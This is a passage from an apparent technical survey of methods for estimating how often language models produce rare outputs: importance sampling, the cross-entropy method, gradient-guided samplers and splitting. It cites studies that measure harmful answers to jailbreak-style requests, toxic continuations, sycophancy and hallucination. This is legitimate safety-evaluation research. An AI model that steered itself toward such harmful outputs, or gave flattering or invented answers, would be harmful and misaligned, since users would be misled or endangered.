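Sample sizes calculated from the variance can be far larger than those calculated from the KL divergence. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, Chatterjee and Diaconis's formulas imply about 3,700 samples by the KL rule and about 2.8 million by the variance. The variance squares the weights, so it depends heavily on sequences that hardly ever occur. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that typical errors can be moderate even when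 the variance is infinite. The KL figure is also rough. In this example, the logarithm of the weight typically varies by about 3.9 nats around its average, so the right number could be 50 times higher or lower than 3,700.

In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) replace the average with an exact condition. As the problem gets harder, the relative error goes to zero if and only if $n$ becomes much larger than $P_S(x)/Q(x)$ for nearly every event rollout the target would produce. They also show that the proposal's hit rate is always at least $\exp(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_S\,\|\,Q))$. A small divergence therefore guarantees plenty of hits, but a proposal can hit often and still have a large divergence.

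### Small differences add up over a long response

A rollout's weight is the product of its token-by-token probability ratios, so small differences between the models compound. The divergence in the sample-size rule is also a sum over tokens. Suppose it averages 0.05 nats per token, meaning the proposal gives each token of a typical event rollout about 5% less probability than the ideal proposal would. Over 400 tokens the divergence is 20 nats, so the required sample size is about $e^{20}$, or 500 million.

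For an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, plain sampling would need only about 100,000 rollouts to reach the same stage. The proposal in this example therefore needs about 5,000 times as many samples as plain sampling, even if every sample is a hit. For 1,000 samples to be enough, the total divergence would have to be below 6.9 nats, or 0.017 nats per token.

Importance sampling is harder with models that reason before answering. Angell and colleagues point out that the weight must cover the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning, 1,000 samples are enough only if the two models diverge by no more than about 0.0014 nats per token. In a conversation, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the model's turns. The user's messages cancel out if the same simulated user talks to both models.

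These figures are based on a divergence spread evenly over the response. When safety training mainly changes the first few tokens, a proposal that changes only those tokens can stay much closer to the ideal one.

### Where proposals come from

The theory of fine-tuning suggests the base model as one candidate. If all the unwanted responses receive the same reward, the reweighting formula leaves their relative proportions unchanged, and $\chi^2$ is zero. A base model that misbehaves 20% of the time would then be only 1.6 nats from the ideal proposal, however rare fine-tuning had made the behaviour. Real fine-tuning also changes tone, length and formatting, and the reward varies between unwanted responses, so in practice the base model matches the ideal proposal much less closely.

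A variant with less safety training may be a closer match, because it shares much of the target's style. Developers often have such variants, since a model usually goes through several versions before release. Another option is the target itself, prompted with extra instructions that make the behaviour more likely. The weight is then the response's probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the altered one.

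Angell and colleagues chose *activation steering*, which shifts a model's internal activations along a direction associated with the behaviour. Stronger steering produces more hits but usually moves the proposal further from the target, so the best strength is a compromise. Steering requires access to the model's weights, which Angell and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Every kind of proposal also requires the probability that the target assigns to each response, and an outside tester of a hosted model may be unable to get it.

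Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the target to produce the event more often, with a penalty for drifting from the original. Their training signal is a graded stand-in for the event, so they can start without examples of it. Steering usually needs examples, which can be hard to collect when the behaviour is very rare.

### Keeping the proposal close to the target

Two modifications can bring a steered proposal closer to the ideal. One is to switch back to the unmodified target after the first few tokens. From then on, the proposal's token probabilities match the target's, so the rest of the response doesn't change the importance weight. If the divergence is 0.05 nats per token, switching after 20 tokens reduces the total for a 400-token response from 20 nats to 1.

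Switching imitates the ideal proposal. Let $g$ be the target's chance of ending in the event, given the tokens so far. At each step, the ideal proposal multiplies the target's probability for a token by the value of $g$ after that token, divided by its value before. Once the event is certain, this factor is 1, and the ideal proposal behaves exactly like the target. Calculating $g$ exactly is infeasible. Yang and colleagues note that even ten tokens from GPT-2, a small early model, have about $10^{47}$ possible continuations. But where safety training is shallow, $g$ changes mainly in the opening tokens, so an early switch loses few hits. It loses many if the target often abandons a harmful opening and refuses.

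The other modification is mixing, in which Angell and colleagues average the steered model's probabilities with the target's at each token so that the proposal can produce anything the target can. This guarantee is weak for long responses. If the target has a 10% share, $Q(x)$ could be as little as $0.1^{20}$ of $P(x)$ after 20 tokens. A stronger alternative is to choose between the two models once, at the start of each rollout, and calculate $Q(x)$ as the weighted average of the two whole-response probabilities. With the same 10% share, no importance weight can then exceed 10. In the worst case, the estimate is about as precise as plain sampling with a tenth as many samples.

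### Tests of the estimator

Angell and colleagues chose one combination of steering strength, mixing share and switching point for each target model. To find it, they ran the cross-entropy method, a search guided by weighted hits from trial runs, on 10% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. They then drew 1,000 samples from the chosen proposal for each of the 313 requests and compared the estimates with those from 10,000 plain samples. The two sets of estimates agreed for most requests. They report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. With 500 plain samples, an event that rare would be missed 95% of the time.

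They ran a similar comparison for two behaviours that can follow innocent questions: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). Each test used 20 leading questions and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

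The StrongREJECT comparison leaves out requests that produced no hits in 10,000 plain samples, so its lowest reference value is 1 in 10,000. It can't confirm smaller estimates, such as one of 5 in a trillion. The lowest reference values also tend to be too high. For example, a request with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a hit and entering the comparison. If it does, its reference value is at least ten times too high, so an accurate weighted estimate would look like a serious underestimate.

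The estimator did less well in an outside test. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for a rival method. With 1,024 samples on three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimator's average estimates were 31% too low, 44% too low and 2.3 times too high. These results are weak evidence against the method itself, because the steered proposal is meant to produce harmful responses more often than the target does, and on the first two requests it produced them less often.

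Their other test is more worrying, because the proposal did produce the event often. The event was a small model continuing a children's story with toxic text, which had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000 but occurred in 45% of the proposal's samples. Yet over 40 repeated runs, the estimates of that probability had a spread of 3.7 in 100,000, three times the probability itself. Plain sampling with the same budget of 14,336 rollouts would have had a standard error of about 2.9 in 100,000, so the proposal's high hit rate did not improve precision.

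To check an estimator on much rarer events, researchers need a true value calculated another way. Yang and colleagues used events such as a particular word appearing in a short output. Along each ordinary rollout, they added up the probabilities the model gave to the word at each step, which yields a precise reference value even if the word never appears. For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value when they used about 1,100 samples from a trained proposal. Plain sampling would need about 92 million samples for the same accuracy, and over 800 times as much compute, even counting the compute used to train the proposal.

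Their gains were smaller for events that could happen in more ways. One event, with a probability of about 6 in a million, required three words in a fixed order, and importance sampling needed 1,020 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Another, with a probability of about 4 in a million, allowed three words in any order, and importance sampling needed 196 times fewer. A harmful answer can take many more forms than either event and is usually much longer than 50 tokens.

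### When the proposal misses a form of the behaviour

A proposal that makes only some forms of a behaviour common can give an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. For example, suppose a target model produces insult A once in a million rollouts and insult B once in 100,000, so the true probability of an insult is 11 in a million. The proposal produces A half the time but B no more often than the target does.

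In 1,000 samples from this proposal, A appears about 500 times, each time with a weight of 0.000002. B has a weight of 1 because both models produce it equally often, but it appears only 0.01 times on average. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether B appears.

| Result of a 1,000-sample run | Share of runs | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B never appears | 99% | about 1 in a million | 11 times too low |
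| B appears once | 1% | about 1 in 1,000 | 91 times too high |

In the 99% of runs without B, the hits all have the same weight, and the relative standard error calculated from them is only about 3%, so the tester would report 1 in a million with apparent confidence. Repeating the run a few times would probably give the same answer. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove more generally that a small variance among the samples doesn't show that an estimate has converged.

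The estimator is still unbiased, since averaging the two rows in proportion to their frequency gives the correct answer, 11 in a million. But that average balances a few very large overestimates against many underestimates, so a tester, who normally sees only one run, will usually get an underestimate. A tester who does draw B might well discard it as an outlier, because it raises the estimate a thousandfold. Doing that routinely would bias the estimator downward.

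For this proposal, the KL rule gives about 28,000 samples, which shows that 1,000 are too few. That figure is still an underestimate, because the average in the KL divergence includes insult A, which the proposal covers well. With 28,000 samples, about three runs in four would still contain no B. The condition from Beh and colleagues requires many more than 91,000 samples. A tester would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing B at all, the same as with plain sampling. Mixing in the target wouldn't help, because the target produces B no more often than the proposal does.

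Real models show the same problem. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) measured how often fine-tuned models write faulty code, using amplified models that fail more often. When a model had to complete one short expression, such as a secure comparison of two secret tokens, its failures took a single form and reweighting was the more accurate of the two estimates tested. When it wrote whole function bodies, its failures took several forms, which the amplified models did not always reproduce, and reweighting was sometimes far off. Yang and colleagues saw severe underestimates when they trained a proposal with too weak a penalty for drifting, because it concentrated on a few easily found versions of the event.

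Changing the definition of the event after sampling can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues tuned a steered proposal to produce highly toxic stories, and its estimate of how often the model writes such stories was only 3% off. When they reused the samples with a lower toxicity threshold, the estimate was 58% too low. The proposal could produce the milder stories, but it had concentrated on the severe ones.

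A proposal should therefore be broad, even if fewer of its samples contain the event. Yang and colleagues advise choosing a training signal that favors every form of the event, even if it also favors some rollouts that don't contain it. If half the samples are irrelevant, the tester needs roughly twice as many, whereas a proposal that neglects insult B makes the usual estimate 11 times too low.

A weighted estimate supports a lower limit on the tail probability $p$. The estimate is never negative and its average is $p$, so it exceeds $20p$ at most 5% of the time. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower limit, whatever the proposal has missed, as long as the judge makes no false positives. The weights don't give an upper limit in the same way, because the samples contain no information about forms of the behaviour that never appeared. An upper limit that assumes nothing about the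 proposal requires plain samples from the target and the rule of three.

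## Searching the input space: the cross-entropy method and gradient guidance

A tester can also make a behaviour more common by changing the prompts instead of the model, which suits behaviours that occur on only a few prompts. Let $P(z)$ be the probability of prompt $z$ in the population the tester cares about, and $Q(z)$ its probability under a proposal distribution that favours prompts likely to produce the behaviour. The tester draws prompts from $Q$, runs the target model on each, and weights each failure (any rollout in the event) by $P(z)/Q(z)$.

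The response's probability cancels out of this weight, because the same model answers in both cases. The tester therefore doesn't need the model's logits, and long answers don't make the weights more variable. The tester does need to know $P(z)$, which is easy when a fixed rule generates the prompts but hard when real users write them.

### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* finds a proposal by trial and error. Reuven Rubinstein introduced it in 1999 as a modification of his earlier method for estimating rare events in networks, and de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, give a standard account. It is easiest to follow for a template, which is a prompt with slots that the tester fills at random, such as a maths problem whose names and numbers can change. The proposal assigns a probability to each possible value of each slot and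 fills the slots independently. The search starts with $Q = P$ and repeats four steps:

1. Draw $N$ prompts from the current proposal and run the target model on each.
2. Keep the *elite*, which here means the prompts that produced a failure.
3. Refit the proposal by setting each value's probability to its share of the elite, counting each prompt by its importance weight.
4. Smooth the result by averaging the refitted probabilities with the old ones.

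After the last round, the tester draws fresh prompts from the final proposal and computes the usual weighted estimate. A poor search makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the proposal can produce every prompt that might cause a failure.

The refit minimises the KL divergence from the ideal proposal. Write $r(z)$ for the query risk of prompt $z$, and $p$ for the average failure rate. Among failures, prompt $z$ appears with probability $Q^*(z) = P(z)\,r(z)/p$, which is the distribution the search aims for. Its divergence from a candidate $Q$ is

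$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q^* \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z Q^*(z)\log Q^*(z) - \sum_z Q^*(z)\log Q(z)$$

Only the second term depends on $Q$. With its minus sign, that term is the cross-entropy that gives the method its name. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising $\sum_z P(z)\,r(z)\log Q(z)$, since the constant $p$ makes no difference. The tester can't compute this sum, but can estimate it from prompts drawn from the current proposal $Q_t$:

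$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{failed}} w_i \log Q(z_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{P(z_i)}{Q_t(z_i)}$$

Maximising this expression is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting with weighted data. Because the slots are independent, $\log Q(z)$ is a sum with one term per slot, and the best probability for value $v$ in slot $j$ is its weighted share of the failures:

$$Q_j(v) = \frac{\sum_{\text{failures with } v \text{ in slot } j} w_i}{\sum_{\text{all failures}} w_i}$$

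### One update worked through

Suppose a template has one slot with 20 equally likely values. One value makes the model fail 2% of the time, and the other 19 make it fail 0.001% of the time, so the overall failure rate is about 0.1%. Of 5,000 prompts drawn uniformly, about 250 contain the bad value, and about five of those fail. The other 4,750 produce about 0.05 failures on average.

All the weights are 1 in the first round, so the refit gives the bad value a probability of 1. If smoothing averages the old and new probabilities, the bad value gets a probability of $0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times 0.05 = 0.525$, and each of the others drops from 0.05 to 0.025. Failures are now about ten times as common. A failure on the bad value has a weight of about 0.095, and a failure on any other value has a weight of 2. Another 5,000 prompts from this proposal would give an estimate of the overall rate with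 a relative standard error of about 15%, compared with 45% for 5,000 uniform prompts.

Without smoothing, the other 19 values would have zero probability, and the search could never return to them. De Boer and colleagues warn that probabilities that reach 0 or 1 often stay there.

Getting closer to $Q^*$ can also make the estimate less precise. In this example, $Q^*$ gives the bad value 99% of the probability, but the variance is lowest when that value gets about 70%. At 99%, a failure on any other value would have a weight of about 100, and the variance would be as high as in plain sampling. A typical run would contain no such failure, so its estimate would be about 1% too low.

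The lowest-variance proposal is proportional to $P(z)\sqrt{r(z)}$, which matches $Q^*$ only when all the prompts that can produce a failure have the same query risk. Here the risks are 2% and 0.001%, so the two distributions differ.

### When the first round finds no failures

The refit needs at least one failure. If the true rate is 1 in a million, ten rounds of 5,000 prompts each have a 95% chance of producing none in total, in which case the search is the same as plain sampling.

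De Boer and colleagues avoid this by using a graded score to set intermediate thresholds. Each round keeps the highest-scoring 1% to 10% of samples as the elite, and the rounds continue until the threshold reaches the level that defines the event. They demonstrate this on a network of five links with random lengths, estimating the probability that the shortest route across it is at least 2 units long. Over five rounds of 1,000 samples each, the threshold rose from 0.58 to 2. A final 100,000 samples then estimated the probability at 1.34 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million samples to be as precise.

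Many events in language models have no suitable score. Yang and colleagues point out that a score can guide the search only if it distinguishes between rollouts outside the event. A judge that gives every refusal a zero provides no guidance. Training a model to predict how close a rollout came to the event would require examples of the event, which the tester doesn't have.

Another solution is to start with proposals that already produce harmful responses. Angell and colleagues did this when they chose the settings for their steered models, applying the cross-entropy objective to responses instead of prompts. They generated trial responses with random combinations of steering strength, mixing share and switching point, and gave the harmful ones their usual importance weights. They then scored every combination on a grid by the weighted log-probability it assigned to those harmful responses.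 Scoring a combination requires only one pass through the model per response, with no new sampling.

For all the target models, the chosen setting gave a lower mean squared error than the other steering strengths they tried. But they used the same setting for a whole set of requests, so it can be a poor choice for an individual request. This may be why the steered proposal produced fewer harmful responses than the target on two requests in Liu and colleagues' test.

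### Five-nines reliability in maths problems

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) were the first to apply the full method to language models, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. They turned nine problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths, into templates with about 100,000 versions each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In each trial, they took a majority vote over several answers to the same problem and counted a wrong or tied vote as a failure.

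For some combinations of model and template, most of the failures involved a single value. In a problem about sweetened drinks, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. These ratios often led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. The fraction 2/7 appeared in 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on a juggling problem, and a field size of 35 appeared in 81% of Gemini's failures on a harvest problem.

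Kim and colleagues ran ten rounds of the search, each time moving the proposal a tenth of the way towards the refit. They then mixed some of the original distribution back in to limit the importance weights. The table shows some of their results when the original makes up 10% of the mixture. The saving is the number of prompts plain sampling needs divided by the number their method needs for an equally narrow confidence interval.

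| Model and problem | Answers per vote | Failures per 1,000 votes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, harvest | 4 | 8.7 | 1.1 times |
| Gemini, harvest | 8 | 1.3 | 2.8 times |
| Gemini, harvest | 16 | 0.95 | 156 times |
| Gemini, popcorn | 16 | 26 | 1.0 times |
| Qwen, fish lengths | 4 | 1.5 | 3.7 times |
| Qwen, fish lengths | 16 | 0.61 | 16 times |
| gpt-oss-20b, juggling | 24 | 0.34 | 4.5 times |

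On the harvest problem, increasing the vote from 8 answers to 16 lowered Gemini's failure rate only slightly but raised the saving from 2.8 to 156. Voting removes occasional slips but leaves problems the model consistently gets wrong. Kim and colleagues' failure distributions imply that problems with a field size of 35 accounted for about 99% of failures with 16 answers, and that nearly all of these involved multiplying 35 by 43. Failures on the popcorn problem were more spread out, and the search saved nothing. Most people use a model without voting, and Kim and colleagues expect smaller savings in that case.

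The figure of 156 is also somewhat optimistic. It comes from the best combination of search size and final sample size, which a tester wouldn't know in advance. It also counts the search prompts towards the final sample. Drawing a fresh final sample would take more prompts in total, but at most twice as many.

The estimates showed differences that a normal accuracy test would miss. With 16 answers per vote, all three models scored above 99.9% on the fish problem, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b.

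However, none of the measured failure rates were as low as the five-nines level of 1 in 100,000. The lowest was 1.7 in 10,000, which is 17 times higher. Kim and colleagues excluded nine of the 27 combinations of model and template from the comparison because they produced no failures among about 100,000 problems with 8 answers per vote. A tester would most want a rare-event method for these cases. The study shows that the search can measure known failures with less computation, but not that it can find failures that plain sampling misses.

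For combinations with no failures, they give an upper bound of 5.3 in a million, based on a million votes. This is also too optimistic, because the votes reused stored answers. They had 40 answers from gpt-oss-20b to each problem, enough for five independent votes of eight answers each, or about 500,000 votes in total. That would support a bound of about 11 in a million, slightly above the 10 in a million needed for five nines.

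### How the search can miss a second failure

A search that finds one kind of failure can become less likely to find another. Suppose two of the 20 values in a slot, A and B, each fail 2% of the time, the others never fail, and each round contains 500 prompts. In the first round, A and B each produce half a failure on average, so there is a 48% chance that exactly one of them produces any failures.

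If it reveals only A, equal smoothing halves B's probability, and every further round without a B failure halves it again. The expected number of B failures in all later rounds is then $\frac14 + \frac18 + \frac1{16} + \dots = \frac12$. B therefore has a 61% chance of never appearing, however long the search continues, and the final estimate will probably be about half the true rate.

If a B failure does appear in the second round, it counts as much as 21 A failures, so the refit moves most of the probability to B. Mixing in the original distribution at the end is a weaker safeguard. With a 10% share, a final sample of 5,000 prompts would still contain only about 0.5 B failures on average. A larger first round works better in this example, since 5,000 prompts would reveal both values about 99% of the time.

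Filling the slots independently causes a different problem. Suppose a template has two slots with the same 20 possible values, and the model fails whenever the two values match. Every value then appears equally often among the failures, so the refit returns the uniform distribution it started with, and the failure rate stays at 5% even with unlimited data. A joint table for the two slots would solve this, but it would need 400 entries instead of 40, and a table for ten such slots would need about 10 trillion.

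### Using gradients to guide the search

Gradients can guide a search before it finds a single failure. Wu and Hilton used them this way in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, the starting point for much of the later work. They estimated how often small transformers with one, two or four layers, using greedy decoding, output a chosen token in response to random prompts. The prompts came from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal strings, Python code and English words, and almost every token was drawn independently.

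The reference probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution. The target tokens were chosen from those with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 samples, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Two of their methods use importance sampling with a *tilted distribution*:

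$$Q(z) \propto P(z)\,\exp\!\big(s(z)/T\big)$$

This has the same form as the optimum of fine-tuning with a KL penalty, with a *score function* $s$ in place of the reward. The score function is a graded measure of how close a prompt comes to producing the event, and here it is based on the target token's logit. A lower $T$ concentrates the proposal more on high-scoring prompts.

*Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) scores each possible token separately at each position, using the gradient of the target logit to estimate how much the logit would rise if that token were there. It averages these gradients over a batch of prompts, updates the proposal and repeats, much like the cross-entropy method with gradients in place of an elite. Because ITGIS treats positions independently, it has the same difficulty with interactions between tokens, as in Wu and Hilton's example of a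 logit that is high only when the last two tokens match.

*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) scores the whole prompt at once, so it can represent interactions between tokens. It samples by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which repeatedly proposes small changes and accepts or rejects each one so that the chain converges to the chosen distribution. At each step, MHIS picks a random position and uses the gradient to choose a candidate replacement token. It must also estimate the constant that makes the tilted probabilities sum to one. ITGIS is unbiased, but MHIS is only approximately unbiased, because this estimate has errors and the chain may not have converged.

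### Estimating without finding an example

Both samplers return zero if they never find a prompt that produces the target token. The Alignment Research Center's summary of Wu and Hilton's work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, describes an extreme case in which a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

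Wu and Hilton therefore also tested two methods of *activation extrapolation*, which fit a distribution to a model's internal activations or logits and use it to estimate the event's probability. The simpler one, *Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD), assumes that the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit follows a normal distribution, and extrapolates from it to estimate the probability that the gap closes.

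*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) records the activations just before the model's final layer. It splits each activation into two parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing the rest, and assumes the parts are independent. It can therefore combine any first part with any second, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target token.

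If both parts contribute equally to the event, QLD needs roughly $1/\sqrt{p}$ samples instead of $1/p$. For a probability of 1 in a billion, that is about 32,000 samples. But QLD assumes the two parts are independent while constructing them only to be uncorrelated, so they may still depend on each other. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy stopped improving before it matched that of the importance samplers, which they attribute to the independence assumption.

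### Comparing the four methods

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the *Itakura–Saito loss*. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so the same relative error gives the same loss at 1 in a billion as at 1 in 100,000. The loss is higher for underestimates: 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The last row is for the best constant guess, which represents plain sampling.

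| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

The two importance samplers did best on average, followed by QLD. GLD barely beat the constant guess. ITGIS was best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton suggest that interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. The order also depended on the prompts, since ITGIS beat MHIS on Spanish text at every model size.

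Even the best results were imprecise. An estimator that was always too low by a factor of four, or always too high by a factor of eleven, would have a loss of about 1.5.

The scores also make the methods look better than they would be in practice. The loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve, $ax^c + b$. They fitted the curve to the true probabilities of other target tokens, which a tester would not normally know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise this step and propose a loss that doesn't need it:

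$$\int_p^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

A small positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates, and the two penalties are roughly equal at $\alpha = 1.5$. Setting $\alpha$ to 2 and $\varepsilon$ to 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

Parulekar and Liu used this loss to compare QLD with their own method, which applies splitting to a model's activations. When the loss penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, their method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would be worse.

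### From single tokens to whole responses

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single-token events are unrealistic, because a developer could filter out a dangerous token. Much of the 2026 work instead studies events that depend on a whole response. Kim and colleagues search over prompts and check the final answer. Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues fix the prompt and search for a better proposal distribution over responses.

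Yang and colleagues use gradients to train their proposal model rather than to choose the tokens in a prompt. They report that reinforcing hits already observed, which resembles the cross-entropy refit, can fail where their search succeeds. Liu and colleagues use a form of splitting instead of training a proposal.

Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates for individual prompts with a search over prompts like Wu and Hilton's. If a tester changed the distributions of both prompts and responses, each weight would be the prompt's probability ratio multiplied by the response's. The estimate could be far too low if the proposal rarely sampled a dangerous kind of prompt or a common form of the harmful response.

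## Splitting a rare event into a chain of likelier ones

The cross-entropy method can't improve its proposal until a sample has failed. *Splitting* instead approaches a rare event through a series of intermediate events, each fairly common among the samples that reached the one before. Suppose one in ten responses exceeds 500 tokens, one in ten of those exceeds 2,000, and one in ten of those exceeds 20,000. The chance of a response exceeding 20,000 tokens is then 1 in 1,000, and a tester can estimate each of the three factors from a modest sample.

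In general, let $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ be events that each contain the next, where $F_m$ is the event of interest. Its probability is exactly

$$p = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

Plain sampling estimates the first factor. Estimating each later factor requires samples from the target distribution restricted to the previous event, and versions of splitting differ mainly in how they obtain these samples.

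Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described the idea in 1951 for simulations of particles passing through a shield. When a simulated particle got deeper into the shield, they replaced it with several copies that shared its weight, so more of the computation went to particles likely to get through. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck (2001) developed *subset simulation* for engineers estimating how often a structure fails. Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader (2007) developed a closely related method, *adaptive multilevel splitting*.

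### The adaptive algorithm

The tester needs a score function that reaches some level $\tau$ exactly when the event occurs. The algorithm starts with $N$ independent samples, called particles, which can be prompts, responses or internal states of the model. It then repeats these steps:

1. Score every particle, and set a threshold that only the best tenth reach.
2. Discard the particles below the threshold.
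3. Copy the survivors until there are $N$ particles again.
4. Refresh the copies by MCMC. Propose a small change to each one, accept or reject it by the usual rule for the original distribution, and also reject any change that takes the score below the threshold.

The extra rule in the last step makes the chain settle on the original distribution restricted to scores above the threshold, which is what the next factor requires. The algorithm stops when at least a tenth of the particles reach $\tau$. If $n_F$ of them do so after $m-1$ thresholds, the estimate is

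$$\hat p = 0.1^{\,m-1} \times \frac{n_F}{N}$$

An event with a probability of 1 in a million takes six factors of one tenth. With 1,000 particles, the first round needs 1,000 evaluations (runs of the target model, each followed by scoring). Each of the other five rounds keeps 100 survivors and generates 900 new particles, which brings the total to 5,500 evaluations. A factor of one tenth estimated from 1,000 independent particles has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{0.9/100}$, or 9.5%. If the errors in the six factors are independent, they combine to $9.5\% \times \sqrt{6}$, or about 23%. The table compares this method with plain sampling.

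| Tail probability | Factors | Evaluations | Relative standard error | Plain samples for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 2,800 | 16% | 37,000 |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 5,500 | 23% | 18.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | 8,200 | 28% | 12 billion |

Making the event a thousand times rarer adds only three factors, whereas plain sampling would need roughly a thousand times as many samples. The share kept at each level can be varied. Keeping the best half would take 20 factors and about 10,500 evaluations for the 1-in-a-million event, and would reduce the error to 14%.

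### Copies that stay too similar

These figures assume that refreshing makes the copies independent, which a few MCMC steps rarely achieve. Au and Beck's formula multiplies the squared relative error of each factor by $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ measures the correlation between particles and is zero if they are independent. If $\gamma$ is 2, it takes three times as many particles to get the same error as with independent ones, and with the number of particles unchanged, the error for the 1-in-a-million event rises from 23% to 40%. Errors at different levels can also be correlated, because each population descends from the one before. In the worst case, these errors add up instead of partly cancelling, and the total error is 57% even if $\gamma$ is zero.

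If every proposed change is rejected, the method produces no new information after the first round. The first selection leaves 100 distinct particles, the second leaves ten and the third leaves one. The population still contains 1,000 particles, but they are all copies of the best original sample, so the threshold can't rise any further.

Refreshing is easiest when particles are lists of numbers, because a small random nudge changes them only slightly. It is harder with prompts, where changing one word can alter the whole response. One alternative for responses is to keep the opening and have the model rewrite the ending, as Dorman and colleagues do.

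### When the score gives no direction

As with the cross-entropy method, a yes/no judge can't guide the search, because it gives every particle outside the event a score of zero, so there is no top-scoring tenth to keep.

A graded score can also lead the search to the wrong place. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to an unusual group, and a tenth of that group triggers the behaviour, so the true probability is 1 in 100,000. Prompts outside the group can score fairly well but never trigger the behaviour, and small changes can't move them into the group.

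With 1,000 particles, about 90% of runs start with no member of the group. In those runs, the thresholds rise until the search stalls at the best score the other prompts can reach. The remaining runs usually start with one member, so the group makes up 1 in 1,000 particles instead of 1 in 10,000, and their estimates are about ten times too high. The average over all runs can still be correct, but no single run is likely to be close. Splitting can reduce the compute needed to get from the group to the event, but it still has to find the group by plain sampling.

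A good score therefore measures how likely a particle is to lead to the event, which may differ from how closely the particle already resembles it. A score based on resemblance might rate an angry customer-service reply as close to an insult, even if the tone always softens afterwards and most actual insults follow a polite opening.

### Splitting responses while the model writes them

A language model writes from left to right, so a tester can split a response before it is finished. The copies diverge as the model samples a continuation for each, so no MCMC is needed. The ideal score for an opening is the probability that the target's continuation ends in the event, which is the quantity $g$ that defines the ideal proposal in importance sampling.

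*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* trains a network to approximate $g$. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), by Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, introduced these learned forecasts, called *twists*, for language models. Let $\psi_t$ be the forecast after $t$ tokens, with $\psi_0$ set to 1. At the end of the response, $\psi$ is 1 if the event has occurred and 0 otherwise. When a proposal $Q$ adds a token, the partial response receives the weight

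$$w_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \times \frac{\psi_t(x_{\le t})}{\psi_{t-1}(x_{<t})}$$

where $x_t$ is the new token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it and $x_{\le t}$ is the text including it. The algorithm then resamples the partial responses in proportion to these weights, copying promising ones and dropping others. Multiplying together the average weight at each step gives the estimate of $p$. With perfect forecasts and the ideal proposal, the first weight would equal $p$ and all the others would equal 1, so the estimate would be exact.

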